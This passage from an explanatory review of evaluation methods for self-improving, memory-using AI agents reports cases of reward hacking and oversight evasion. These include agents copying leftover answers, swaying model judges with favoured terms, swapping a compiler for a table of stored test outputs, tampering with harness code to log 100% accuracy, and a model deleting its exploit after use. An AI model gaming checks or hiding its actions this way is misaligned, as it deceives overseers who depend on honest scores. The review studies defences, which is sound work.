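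Saved copies also help to find the cause of a drop in score. Text files take up little space, so a tester can save a copy after every task and test only four of them at first. If the delivery score drops sharply between two of these checkpoints, the tester can narrow the search by testing the copy halfway between them, and a few more tests should identify the harmful update.

### Gains that come and go

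*Beyond Endpoint Performance* applies this procedure in EvoPathBench, a benchmark of 1,800 short streams in which agents trade in simulated markets. Each stream has five learning episodes and six checkpoints, one before the first episode and one after each. The markets follow hidden patterns, such as a lasting trend or prices that return to an underlying value. A third of the streams repeat one pattern, a third start with one and then move on to others, and a third reverse the pattern after three episodes. The score is the trading return minus penalties for breaking limits, and the published gains appear to be in percentage points.

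On the reversed streams, the checkpoint scores show changes that a final score would miss. SkillBoost drafts several versions of a skill document and saves the best one that passes its checks. On the new pattern, it scored 0.28 below a non-learning baseline before seeing any evidence of the reversal, 0.38 above it after one new episode, and level with it after two. SkillOpt, which makes small edits to a single document, started level with the baseline, fell to 0.56 below it and finished 0.44 above it. However, no method's adaptation was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so these changes are weak evidence about either method.

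On the streams that repeat one pattern, SkillOpt beat the baseline by 0.76 on held-out episodes similar to its training and scored 0.27 below it on less similar ones. Turning off its skill document changed its score across the held-out episodes by only 0.03, so the document explains little of its average lead. SkillBoost gained 1.60 on the similar episodes and 0.54 on the less similar ones, and it lost 1.24 when its document was turned off, which is much better evidence that it had learned something useful.

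The forgetting results need the same care. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* counts a loss whenever an agent scores lower on an old pattern after learning three others. SkillOpt had a loss on 20.8% of paths. The baseline, which saves nothing and so has nothing to forget, had one on 23.6%. Counting only drops makes random variation look like forgetting, so the benchmark subtracts the baseline's losses.

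The paper also reports that a minority of paths account for most of the forgetting. The worst tenth of paths produced about 87% of the total loss for SkillOpt and about 81% for the baseline, so the concentration is mostly a feature of the trading scores. SkillOpt's losses in that tenth were still larger, averaging 12.7 against the baseline's 7.5.

A separate experiment tested whether agents fail to think of good updates or fail to choose them. When a simple updater drafted four candidate documents instead of one, the best candidate's gain on unseen episodes rose by 0.50, but the gain from the document it saved rose by only 0.33. The updater's validation agreed with the results on unseen episodes only 57% of the time. Stricter acceptance rules cut the rate of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the updater then missed a better candidate 16.5% of the time.

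Some of this shortfall is probably luck. One fixed SkillBoost document, tested 50 times on the same episode, had an average gain of 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.91. With that much variation, one of four equally good documents will score higher than the others by chance. Retesting the top scorer on new episodes would show how much the updater really missed.

Protecting old skills can also prevent necessary changes. In one reversed stream, a candidate document improved the score on the new task by 12.1 points and lowered the average on earlier tasks by 2.9. SkillBoost rejected it because too many old cases got worse. But the old rule no longer applied, so an agent working in the new market would have been better off with the rejected document.

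### Memory that decays as the agent rewrites it

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewriting notes can hurt an agent's performance even when the experience behind them is sound, in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and gave it the correct solutions as material for its notes. When GPT-5.4 wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19 puzzles after 10 rounds of refreshing them, and after 50. When it updated the notes after each puzzle, it solved only 10 of the 19 by the tenth round.

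Both versions had the same correct solutions, so the method of updating probably caused the difference. But the fall from 100% overstates the harm, because the puzzles were chosen because GPT-5.4 had already solved them. On a wider set of 33 puzzles, each of which it solved at least once in ten runs, the model averaged 58.5% without memory. With notes, it averaged 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten. A loss of about 20 points is therefore a better estimate.

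More capable agents with full control of their memory showed a similar pattern over 400 steps. These are their accuracies in percent:

| Base model | No memory | Highest score | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

The highest of several noisy scores is partly luck, so the true declines are probably somewhat smaller. The test set has 50 puzzles, and all the scores are multiples of two, so GPT-5.5's 12-point fall may amount to only six puzzles. Sonnet 5 finished 8 points above its score without memory, although the paper describes every model as falling back to that level or below.

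To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order but restricted how it could update its memory:

| Permitted updates | Accuracy at step 400 |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old notes | 43.2% |
| Add notes, with old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add notes, with old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw transcripts and write no notes | 76.6% |

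They call rewriting the most damaging step, but the table doesn't clearly support this. Letting the model only add notes, not rewrite them, raised accuracy by 6.8 points, and also hiding the old notes raised it by another 20. Mistakes in early notes may have influenced later ones even when the model couldn't edit the early notes. The version that could also delete notes did 14 points better than the one that could only add them, so removing bad notes seems to help.

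The raw transcripts did best, much as full context did in Continual Learning Bench. They also make a useful control at each checkpoint. If an agent does worse with its notes than with the transcripts behind them, the notes have lost something useful. Prompt length probably didn't cause the decline, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points. But an agent that works for months can't keep every transcript in its prompt, so it will eventually have to select or summarise them.

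### Interference between kinds of task

A note can be correct and still do harm if the agent applies it to the wrong tasks. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, isolated this effect with a 12-round stream of faulty programs. The faults fall into nine families, such as errors in boundary conditions or in the ordering of results. After each round, a model proposes a 360-character skill, which is accepted only if it passes a series of tests. Hidden tests then measure the agent on all nine families, including those it has not yet encountered.

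In each of eight streams, the agent accepted only one skill, a rule about boundary conditions from the first round. The acceptance tests check whether a new skill harms performance on earlier problem families, but in the first round there were no earlier families to test. When the agent used the skill on every task, its score on boundary problems rose by 0.398 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its score fell by 0.461 on a family labelled "missing" and by 0.234 on rotation problems. Boundary problems are one of nine families, so the gain added only 0.044 (0.398/9) to the overall average, while losses on other families subtracted 0.112.

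Cheng and colleagues then combined saved answers from two runs, taking the answers to boundary problems from the run with the skill and all other answers from a run without it. The average score over the stream was 0.713 when the skill applied everywhere, 0.775 with no skill and 0.816 when it applied only to boundary problems. Since the skill and the saved answers were the same, the difference between 0.713 and 0.816 comes entirely from where the agent used the skill.

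Another experiment used 27 new streams in random orders, in which the agent could accumulate skills for different families. Keeping separate skills for the families gave an average of 0.848, compared with 0.785 for a shared skill and 0.793 for no updates. But the agent received each task's family label from the benchmark. When it used a learned classifier instead, the average fell to 0.810, eliminating about 70% of the gain over no updates.

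These streams are a limited test of retention. All 63 accepted skills went to families that had none, and the agent never replaced a skill, so rewriting could not have made any skill worse. The benefit may also depend on the base model. GPT-OSS-120B showed no clear difference, scoring 0.909 without updates and 0.914 with separate skills.

*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* tests agents that must recognise the kind of task themselves. It compares three methods on the same base model, Gemini 3.6 Flash. ReasoningBank retrieves the most similar stored lesson, GEPA rewrites a strategy section included in every prompt, and Meta-Harness can edit the prompt, the memory and skill files, and the control code.

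One stream contains two kinds of task that call for opposite behaviour. In the first 50 tasks, the user leaves out necessary details and the agent should ask for them. In the next 50, the user supplies everything and unnecessary questions are penalised. GEPA gained 15.5 points on the first kind during the first block, but only 2.5 points of that gain remained after the second. The share of first-kind test episodes in which the agent asked for details rose from about 5% to 29.8%, then fell to 11.2%. GEPA finished 6.5 points up on the second kind, so its final average gain was still 4.5 points.

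ReasoningBank kept its old lessons but often retrieved the wrong ones. By the end, it retrieved a lesson from the second kind of task in 52% of tests on the first kind, and its gain on the first kind had fallen from 12.5 to 4.5 points. Requests of different kinds were as similar as requests of the same kind (about 0.84 on the same similarity scale), so no similarity threshold could have separated them.

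Learning can also harm an agent's performance on kinds of task it has not yet seen. In a longer stream, GEPA learned from two sets of database questions and wrote instructions to explore before answering. This lowered its score by 6.8 points on the tasks that require asking the user, none of which it had seen yet. A tester who rechecks only old kinds of task would miss this.

Across four streams, GEPA learned the most in each block (6.2 points on average) and had the largest losses outside it (4.3 points). ReasoningBank learned 3.3 points and lost 1.9. The paper concludes that methods trade stability for plasticity. Stability here means small losses on other kinds of task, which is different from the measure of that name in Continual Learning Bench. Meta-Harness doesn't fit the pattern well, since it learned less than ReasoningBank on average (2.2 points) and lost slightly more (2.1).

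The paper's method of calculating the two measures also exaggerates the trade-off. Both use the score at the end of a block, so a score that is high by chance makes the agent appear to have learned more and to have forgotten more afterwards. Testing each copy twice, and using one result for learning and the other for forgetting, would remove this link. The smaller losses may also be noise, since the unmodified agent's reported scores on the same kind of task differ by up to 2 points between streams. GEPA's 13-point loss is much too large to explain this way.

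### When each task is a research project

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* uses nine streams of three to five related machine-learning research tasks, such as forecasting electricity use or finding the equation behind noisy data. For each task, the agent has 30 minutes to write code, run experiments and choose a final solution. The researchers use hidden tests to score every solution the agent submits, so they can follow its progress within a task and from one task to the next.

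Experience helped mainly at the start of each task. A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents that kept their earlier session and files led those that started fresh by an average of 24.0 points out of 100. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead. Opus 5 finished 0.9 points lower with its experience than without it.

The benchmark's main measure averages an agent's best score so far over the 30 minutes, counting it as zero until the first valid solution. On this measure, Kimi K3 gained 21.3 points and Sonnet 4.6 gained 20.9, while the other three agents gained 3.0 to 7.5.

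A faster start could explain nearly all of the two largest gains. With experience, Kimi K3 produced its first valid solution 9.2 minutes sooner, which is 31% of the time limit. If that solution scored about 70 (an assumed figure), having it sooner would add 0.31 × 70 = 21.7 points. The agent may have remembered how to load the data and submit a valid file rather than anything about which models work.

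Some evidence suggests that more than this carried over. On the synthetic tasks, four of the five agents gained more from experience on every later task than on the first, where they had no earlier work to use. But giving agents written insights from related tasks changed how they began without consistently improving their final results.

Most of these figures come from one pair of runs per agent because runs are expensive. In three repeats with GPT-5.6-Sol, the gain on the main measure varied by up to 7.1 points, more than the model's average gain of 6.1. The smaller gains aren't reliable without more runs.

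The value of an early lead depends on the deadline. A team that allows only eight minutes per task would benefit from the agent's experience, while one that always uses the full half hour would see almost no difference. Reporting the lead at several points in the task lets readers find the figure for their own time limit.

### How long is long enough?

Most streams are short compared with real use. EvoPathBench allows five updates, the code-repair stream has 12 rounds, and Continual Learning Bench has at most 120 tasks in a sequence. Stopping a test early can reverse its conclusion. On ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that the benefit of memory peaked near step 20 and declined through step 100, so a test that ended at step 20 would have missed the decline.

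The number of tasks matters less than what happens to the agent's memory during them. If an agent adds 300 tokens of notes per task and has room for 30,000 (invented numbers), it first has to delete or compress notes around task 100, so a 60-task stream can't test how well it does that. The run should continue well past that point, bring back old kinds of task after a long gap, and include enough updates for a mistaken lesson to spread, as happened with the web agents. If the held-out scores are still rising or falling at the last checkpoint, the run is too short to predict what comes next.

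Deployed agents also work over weeks, with scheduled jobs and sessions that end overnight. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Apple that runs such schedules on a simulated clock. The clock runs in real time while the agent works, so its programs and timers behave normally. When nothing is running, the clock jumps to the next scheduled event, such as a new message or a nightly job that tidies the agent's memory, so a month-long scenario can finish in hours.

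Jung and colleagues used it to run 30 simulated workdays, containing 346 rounds of work, with ten base models. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 passed 48.6% of the rounds without memory, 60.4% with the built-in memory and 74.0% with an added system called Hindsight. Each figure is an average over the whole month, so it doesn't show whether the benefit grew or faded by the last week. Testing frozen copies of the agent after each simulated week would show that change.

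Simulated time includes only the events the designer scheduled. The schedule is fixed before each jump, so nothing unexpected can happen during a skipped weekend. In a real office, a colleague might edit a shared file, a website might change its layout, or users might stop sending difficult work after a bad week. Designers can script such events, but only the ones they think of. The simulated clock also applies only to programs running inside the system. Outside websites and model providers still use the real date, and a model that its provider replaces every few months will probably stay the same throughout a run that takes hours of real time.

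Even when a benchmark skips idle time, the agent still has to do all the work. Running 346 rounds once for every pairing of ten models with ten combinations of harness and memory takes 34,600 rounds. Continual AutoResearch has 41 tasks of up to 30 minutes each, so one pair of runs can take about 41 hours per agent.

Measuring an agent's improvement can cost more than the learning itself. The main EvoPathBench experiments used 1.84 billion tokens, at a list price of 36,280 yuan (roughly $5,000), although each stream had only five updates. Writing and revising memories and skills took about 6% of the tokens, and the rest went to doing and testing tasks. Cheap tasks make longer studies possible. Cheng and colleagues spent only $16.23 on their experiments with the base model Qwen3-Coder-Next, because each task is a short program.

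In the refund and delivery example, testing 100 held-out tasks at four checkpoints, with and without the notes, takes 800 attempts, four times as many as the stream. Running the tests without notes at only the first and last checkpoints would save 200 attempts, enough to double the length of the stream. The tester would lose some ability to tell when the base model or the environment changed, but could see whether the notes kept helping for another 200 tasks.

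## When the agent learns to satisfy the grader

Frozen copies and held-out tasks still need a grader, and an agent can learn to satisfy the grader without getting better at the work. This is a bigger problem in a task stream than in an ordinary benchmark, because the agent can save a shortcut and reuse it. If the agent's code or weights also change, later versions inherit the shortcut.

Suppose an agent can honestly solve half its tasks and never improves (invented numbers). On each task, it has a 2% chance of finding a shortcut that turns 60% of its failures into passes. Without memory, it has to find the shortcut afresh every time and scores about 51% throughout. With memory, the chance that it knows the shortcut by task *t* is 1 − 0.98^*t*, so its expected score is

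0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.98^*t*)

This gives 51% on the first task, 69% on task 50, 76% on task 100 and 79% on task 200. The curve rises quickly and then flattens, as a real learning curve often does.

The controls described so far would not expose the shortcut. The gain over the stateless baseline is 25 points by task 100, and more runs would only confirm it. The measured null stays near zero because an unchanged agent accumulates nothing. A frozen copy keeps the shortcut, which works just as well on the held-out tasks if the same grader marks them. Single runs offer a clue because the score jumps at the task where the agent found the shortcut, while the average over many runs is smooth. But a legitimate discovery, such as the required answer format, produces the same jump, so the tester has to look at what the agent saved.

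An agent can learn to satisfy the grader without intending to. The web agent that estimated driving distances from straight-line distances saved the method because the grader sometimes accepted it. An agent learns both how to do the task and what the grader accepts from the same feedback, and a memory system that keeps whatever scored well can't separate methods that do the task from methods that only satisfy the grader.

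Most of the weaknesses that make this possible fall into four groups:

| Weakness | What it means | Lesson an agent might save |
|---|---|---|
| Answers within reach | The agent can read reference answers or old results | Look for earlier results first |
| Weak checks | The grader looks for a sign of success, such as a keyword | Always include the keyword |
| Persuadable model judges | Wording affects the verdict more than content does | Use the terms the judge likes |
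| Editable scoring files | The agent can change the program or record that sets its score | Adjust the scoring before starting |

### Forty-seven out of 47

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running systems that rewrite an agent's instructions to raise its score, mostly for reviewing contracts. In some early runs, the agents worked in folders that still contained results from previous evaluations. They read the expected answers in these files and copied them, scoring 47 out of 47 on one set of contracts. With the same instructions, agents scored 32 out of 47 (68.1%) in a clean environment. Across six test sets, agents that copied answers always scored 100%, while the clean scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

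A badly written test case revealed the copying. It required the agent to report a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal violation, which no one reading the contract honestly would do. A score of 46 might have been taken for excellent work.

The 31.9-point difference may overstate the effect of copying, because the clean environment also removed the agents' tools. Wahi reports that prompts written for agents with tools could send agents without them into loops, until the prompts included a stronger instruction not to attempt tool calls. Each score also comes from a single run. A clean environment that kept the tools would give a fairer comparison.

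Leftover results are a kind of persistent state, even though nobody meant the agent to carry them forward. If a tester clears the whole folder for the stateless baseline but keeps it for the learning agent, only the learning agent can copy answers, and any advantage from copying counts as gain.

Such a habit could also become permanent. In three cases in Wahi's records, the optimizer (the model that rewrites the instructions) proposed telling the agent to read files or run commands. An automatic check rejected these edits. They may have been harmless, but if the check had accepted an instruction to search the folder, it would have passed to every later version of the agent.

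Other failures involved no forbidden files. One optimizer found that a model judge favoured certain terms and put them into every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's accuracy at finding contract problems stayed the same. In another case, a data error marked a correct warning about missing tax clauses as wrong. The optimizer removed the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the score but made the agent worse at its job.

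### Faster parts, no faster whole

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an earlier study of agents that improve code over 100 rounds. On 43 KernelBench tasks, the agent tries to speed up a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a graphics chip. The agent sees how fast the kernel runs alone, while a hidden test measures how fast a whole model trains with it. On ten ALE-Bench problems, such as scheduling and packing, the agent sees its score on a few cases, while the hidden test uses the full set.

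In this evaluation, an outcome counts as reward hacking if the visible score improves and the hidden score does not. By this definition, agents based on three models from 2025 hacked 73.8% of KernelBench cases and 46.8% of ALE-Bench cases.

These figures measure how often a visible gain failed to produce a real one, and the share of agents that cheated could be much lower. If an operation takes up 2% of training time, a kernel that runs it twice as fast shortens training by only 1%, and measurement noise could easily hide that. The agent would then count as a hacker even though it had done exactly what it was asked. On ALE-Bench, the label mostly means that a program worked better on the visible cases than on the rest.

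The gap between visible and real success on KernelBench grew from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that longer searches increasingly exploit the visible test. But the gap would also grow if a constant share of visible improvements were real, because more tasks show a visible improvement after 100 steps than after 10. Knowing what share of the new improvements in each period carried over to the hidden test would help distinguish between these explanations.

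The main part of *SpecBench* describes a clearer case. An agent was building a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. It first produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same search, it replaced the compiler with a table of stored outputs for the visible test programs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure compared only visible scores, so it chose the table. A chart of those scores would have shown a 44-point gain while the hidden-test score fell to zero.

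### Can be gamed, or was gamed?

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a coding agent that searches a benchmark for ways to score without doing the tasks, then writes a program to prove that they work. BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten widely used agent benchmarks. On nine of them, its programs got nearly perfect scores without solving a single task. The ten include WebArena and SWE-bench Verified, which supplied much of the evidence in earlier sections.

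The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor measure of how dangerous they are. Most flaws affect either a single task or the whole benchmark, and one that affects the whole benchmark can do more damage than dozens that affect single tasks.

BenchJack shows that these benchmarks can be gamed, but not that any published gain was false. It had the benchmark's code and was looking for exploits, while an agent trying to buy a mouth guard on a test website may never look for them. The small effects of memory on WebArena are also evidence against widespread gaming there. Ye and colleagues measured a gain of only 1.5 points from ReasoningBank in the default order, and a memory system that had discovered a way to pass nearly every task would probably have gained much more.

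To show that a result was gamed, a tester needs evidence from the run itself. Wang, Li and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, which had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the project's stored history of changes. Without copying, it could have scored anywhere from about 61%, if it failed all those tasks, to 81.4%, if it solved them all. Running the tasks again without the history would show how many it could solve.

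A claim about learning also requires comparing how often the learning agent and its stateless baseline exploit a flaw in the grader. If they exploit it equally often, both scores are too high, but the agent's gain over the baseline may be roughly right or even too small. The gain is false to the extent that experience made the agent better at exploiting the flaw.

### Edits that later versions inherit

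*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examines published records of real runs for signs of gaming. The runs come from four systems that repeatedly revise an agent's code or workflow, and one automated research system that changes its own workspace. The paper defines *harness tampering* as an edit that breaks a rule the harness should follow, such as recording the true result or using only permitted data. In its example, two lines in a large and mostly useful edit record the agent's accuracy as 100%, whatever it really was.

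A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, was used to review the changes from each iteration. It flagged tampering in 18.3% of iterations for AFlow, 63.1% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, 73.6% for HyperAgents and 84.6% for ADAS, and in 29.6% for the automated research system, ScientistOne.

Many of the reported edits survived. The best final agents from HyperAgents contained an average of 5.2 of them, and those from the Darwin Gödel Machine contained 3.5. Some appeared in the first ten iterations and were still present after 80 to 100. This is better evidence of inheritance than the code-optimization study's, because it follows particular edits from one version to the next.

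The auditor's errors make the rates uncertain. In a test with planted edits, Luna found 74.9% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If an iteration contained ten harmless edits that looked as suspicious as the planted ones, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.937¹⁰ = 48%. Ordinary edits probably look less suspicious, because the planted ones imitated tampering in the same place in the code. Still, when 60% or 70% of iterations are flagged, many of them could be false alarms.

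The definition also covers edits whether or not they raised the score, so attaching the wrong version number to a log entry counts, as does inflating accuracy. In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings concerned evaluation code, where an effect on scores is more plausible. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30% of the findings concerned record-keeping. A tester could measure the effect on scores by undoing the inherited edits in a final agent and scoring both versions with a program that neither can change.

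### Keeping answers and scoring code out of reach

Isolation is the first defence to put in place, because it keeps shortcuts out of the agent's memory. The agent submits its work to a grader on a separate system, and the answers, scoring code and old results never enter the agent's workspace. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests programs that agents write for specialised AI chips, includes this separation in its specification from the start.

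Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured the benefit of protections against reward hacking with 13 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The tasks included searching logs and speeding up programs, in a setup that resembled common benchmarks. Limiting file access, protecting the scoring code and checking each step cut the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the protections did not make honest work noticeably harder.

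Good behaviour on easy tasks is a poor substitute for isolation. Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits on Thaman's standard tasks, but used them in 1.2% of runs on harder versions with the same opportunities to cheat. All 13 models used exploits more often on the harder versions, although the increase for any one model with a rate near zero could be chance. If a stream gets harder over time, an agent that didn't cheat on the first 50 tasks may cheat on later ones.

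Repairing a badly isolated benchmark is difficult. After one round of repairs, BenchJack's original exploits rarely worked, but a new search found others, and the share of hackable tasks fell by more than half in only four of the ten benchmarks. A benchmark whose agent and grader share an environment may need a new design. In the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of repair brought the share of hackable tasks below 10%. BenchJack found no remaining exploits in two of these, WebArena and the desktop-task benchmark OSWorld, but some could still exist. The same coding agent, Claude Code, carried out both the attacks and the repairs, so it could have missed the same flaws in both.

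Isolation doesn't stop an agent from swaying a judge with the wording of a legitimate answer, as in Wahi's jump from 23.1% to 80.0%. It also doesn't remove shortcuts the agent saved before the tester closed the gap, so the agent needs a fresh start as well as a protected grader.

### Using a second, hidden grader

A second, hidden grader can detect shortcuts that isolation does not prevent. The agent learns from the visible grader's feedback and never receives any from the hidden one. If its score from the visible grader rises by 20 points over a stream of tasks and its score from the hidden grader rises by 3, most of the 20-point gain is specific to the visible grader.

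The second grader matters most when the agent helps to produce its own feedback. Jiang classifies such agents as self-evolving. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns that a checking procedure that judges changes to itself could learn to meet its own standard without getting better, and therefore has an independent evaluator judge those changes. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) also recommends keeping the success check outside the improving system's control. It suggests screening new versions in simulation or on stored records, then testing the few that pass on real robots.

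An additional grader catches only the failures it tests for. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed every test in a respected public suite but only 83.3% of their hidden tests. The public suite checks that valid programs run correctly, while the hidden tests also check that the compiler rejects invalid ones, which it often failed to do. Hidden tests that covered only valid programs would have missed this problem.

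A gap between the two graders' scores doesn't prove that the agent took a shortcut. One agent's database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its features worked separately and failed in combination. Ordinary software defects like these need a different remedy from cheating.

Small hidden sets are also unreliable. Most of Wahi's had four to eight cases, so one case could change the score by 12 to 25 points. If the tester uses the hidden score to choose between versions, it is no longer an independent check. Agents that rewrite their own code make this problem worse.

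### Reading the transcripts

Reading a random sample of transcripts can reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to test for, but the sample has to be fairly large. If 5% of attempts contain a shortcut, there is a 36% chance that a random sample of 20 attempts will include none of them (0.95²⁰).

In a stream, the tester can find the notes that the agent retrieves most often and read the transcripts that produced them. The tester can also read the attempts just before and after a sudden rise in score. This targeted reading helps find shortcuts, but estimating how common they are requires the random sample.

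Readers should check what the agent did as well as the reasons it gave. In Thaman's tests of models with visible reasoning, 28% of exploits had no stated rationale. Wang, Li and colleagues also mention an Anthropic report of a model that deleted its exploit after using it, so the log of the agent's actions should be stored where the agent can't edit it.

Thaman's automatic rules flagged exploits based on the files and commands that agents used. A manual check of 50 unflagged runs found no exploits, but that result is compatible with exploits in about 6% of all unflagged runs. At that rate, the rules would have missed almost as many exploits as they found.

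Asking the agent to review its own work is less dependable. Zhao and colleagues had agents look back for signs of reward hacking whenever their visible score improved. The hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench.

Wahi now deliberately adds impossible cases to test sets, because an agent that passes one has probably seen the answer. The chance of catching an agent this way depends on how often it copies answers. If it copies on 20% of tasks, one impossible case has about a 20% chance of exposing it, and ten have about an 89% chance. An agent that copies selectively could avoid being caught by any of them. When tasks arrive in a stream, the tester should also withhold feedback on the impossible cases, since an agent told that it failed one may save a false lesson.

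### Removing the shortcut and testing again

A tester who finds a suspicious note can measure how much of the gain depends on it by deleting the note from a frozen copy of the agent and running both versions on the same held-out tasks. Suppose the agent scores 50% without memory, 70% with its full memory and 54% with the note deleted (invented numbers). The note then accounts for 16 of the 20 points gained. Deleting an unrelated note of similar length from a third copy would show whether any deletion lowers the score.

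The 16-point gain may still be real, because one note can contain both a shortcut and useful advice. Running the agent with its original memory and a properly isolated grader helps separate their effects. If the agent still scores 70%, the gain did not depend on the grader's weakness. If it drops to 54%, the gain depended on something that isolation removed.

Deleting a shortcut works best when it is stored in a separate note. Even then, the agent may have repeated it in many notes with different wording, so removing one would change little. If the agent edits its own code, later changes may rely on the bad edit, and undoing it can break legitimate parts of the code. If training has put the shortcut into the model's weights, the tester has no note to delete and must return to an earlier version. The agent can also rediscover the shortcut if it keeps learning in the same environment.

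### Reporting scores with and without flagged attempts

Even when testers detect cheating, they have to decide how to count it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. It detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Three ways of treating those attempts gave very different estimates:

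| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as either failure or success requires an assumption about whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several long tasks, which matter most for an estimate this high. Even before that, only five of the suite's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

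These figures measure a released model on separate tasks, so they are not evidence about learning across a stream of tasks. But the same choice about how to count shortcuts can change the sign of a learning result. As an invented example, suppose an agent with memory passes 120 of 200 tasks, using a shortcut in 30 of them, while its stateless baseline passes 100 without shortcuts. The gain is 10 points if the shortcut passes count as successes and −5 points if they count as failures. If those 30 tasks are excluded for both agents and the baseline solved half of the remaining 170, the gain is about 3 points.

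Publishing all three results lets readers see how much depends on the choice, but the results account only for shortcuts that the tester detected. Tasks in a stream also affect one another. An agent that takes a shortcut on task 20 may not learn something that solving it properly would have taught and that would have helped on task 60. A later unflagged pass may also rely on a note from a flagged one. Recounting the old scores can't correct for these effects, so a tester who finds many flagged attempts should fix the grader and run the stream again from an empty state.

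## Testing agents that rewrite their own code or instructions

Most agents that rewrite their own harness improve through the same loop. A language model reads the current code or instructions along with records of failed tasks, and proposes a changed version. The loop scores that version on a set of tasks, keeps it if it scores well, and repeats from one of the kept versions. After dozens of rounds, researchers compare the best version's score with the starting agent's.

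The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code, is the best-known early example. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced it in 2025. It keeps an archive of versions instead of only the best one, because a mediocre version can contain a change that proves useful later. Over 80 rounds, its success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The improved agent also did better than the original with other base models, and versions developed on Python tasks did better in other programming languages.

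These extra tests are important because a loop that picks the highest score also picks the luckiest one, even when nobody exploits the grader.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a loop produces 50 versions, each with a true success rate of 50%, and tests each one on 60 tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) = 0.0645, or 6.45 points. The highest of 50 independent scores lies about 2.25 standard errors above the average, so the top score should be about 50 + 2.25 × 6.45 = 64.5%. A chart of the best score so far would show a gain of about 14.5 points, although no version is better than the first.

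The excess depends on the number of versions and tasks:

| Versions tested | Expected best score, 60 tasks each | Expected best score, 240 tasks each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 59.9% | 55.0% |
| 50 | 64.5% | 57.3% |
| 100 | 66.2% | 58.1% |

Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the excess, while doubling the number of versions from 50 to 100 adds less than two points to it. The excess is also smaller if some tasks are much easier than others. If every version solves half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the average score is still 50%, but the best of 50 versions should score only about 58.7%.

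Luck alone can't explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point rise on SWE-bench. Even with only 60 tasks per version, the best of 80 equally good versions would score about 16 points above its true success rate by chance.

A version that scored well by luck can also stall the search. Suppose the current best version got lucky and solved 39 of 60 tasks, and the loop then finds a version whose true success rate is 55%. The new version needs at least 40 successes to replace it and has about a 5% chance of getting them. Retesting the current best version alongside each new one would make the comparison fairer.

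Testing the winner on 60 new tasks removes the excess, so its expected score is 50% again. The new score still has a standard error of 6.45 points, so it could easily be 56%, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. Rerunning the winner on the original 60 tasks is a weaker check, because some of its edits may suit only those tasks.

### Using the held-out tasks again

The excess comes back if the tester keeps reusing the same held-out tasks. Suppose a team tests its winner on 60 held-out tasks, dislikes the score, changes the loop's settings and runs the whole search again. If it does this ten times without any real improvement, its best held-out score should be about 59.9%, the same as for the best of ten versions in the table. This happens even though the agents never saw the held-out tasks, because the team used those tasks to choose between versions.

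The usual solution is to divide the tasks into three sets. The editing model learns from the first, the loop uses the second to choose between versions, and the team uses the third once, at the end. If the team has to use the third set again, it should report how many times it used the set and every score.

### One model edits, another is tested

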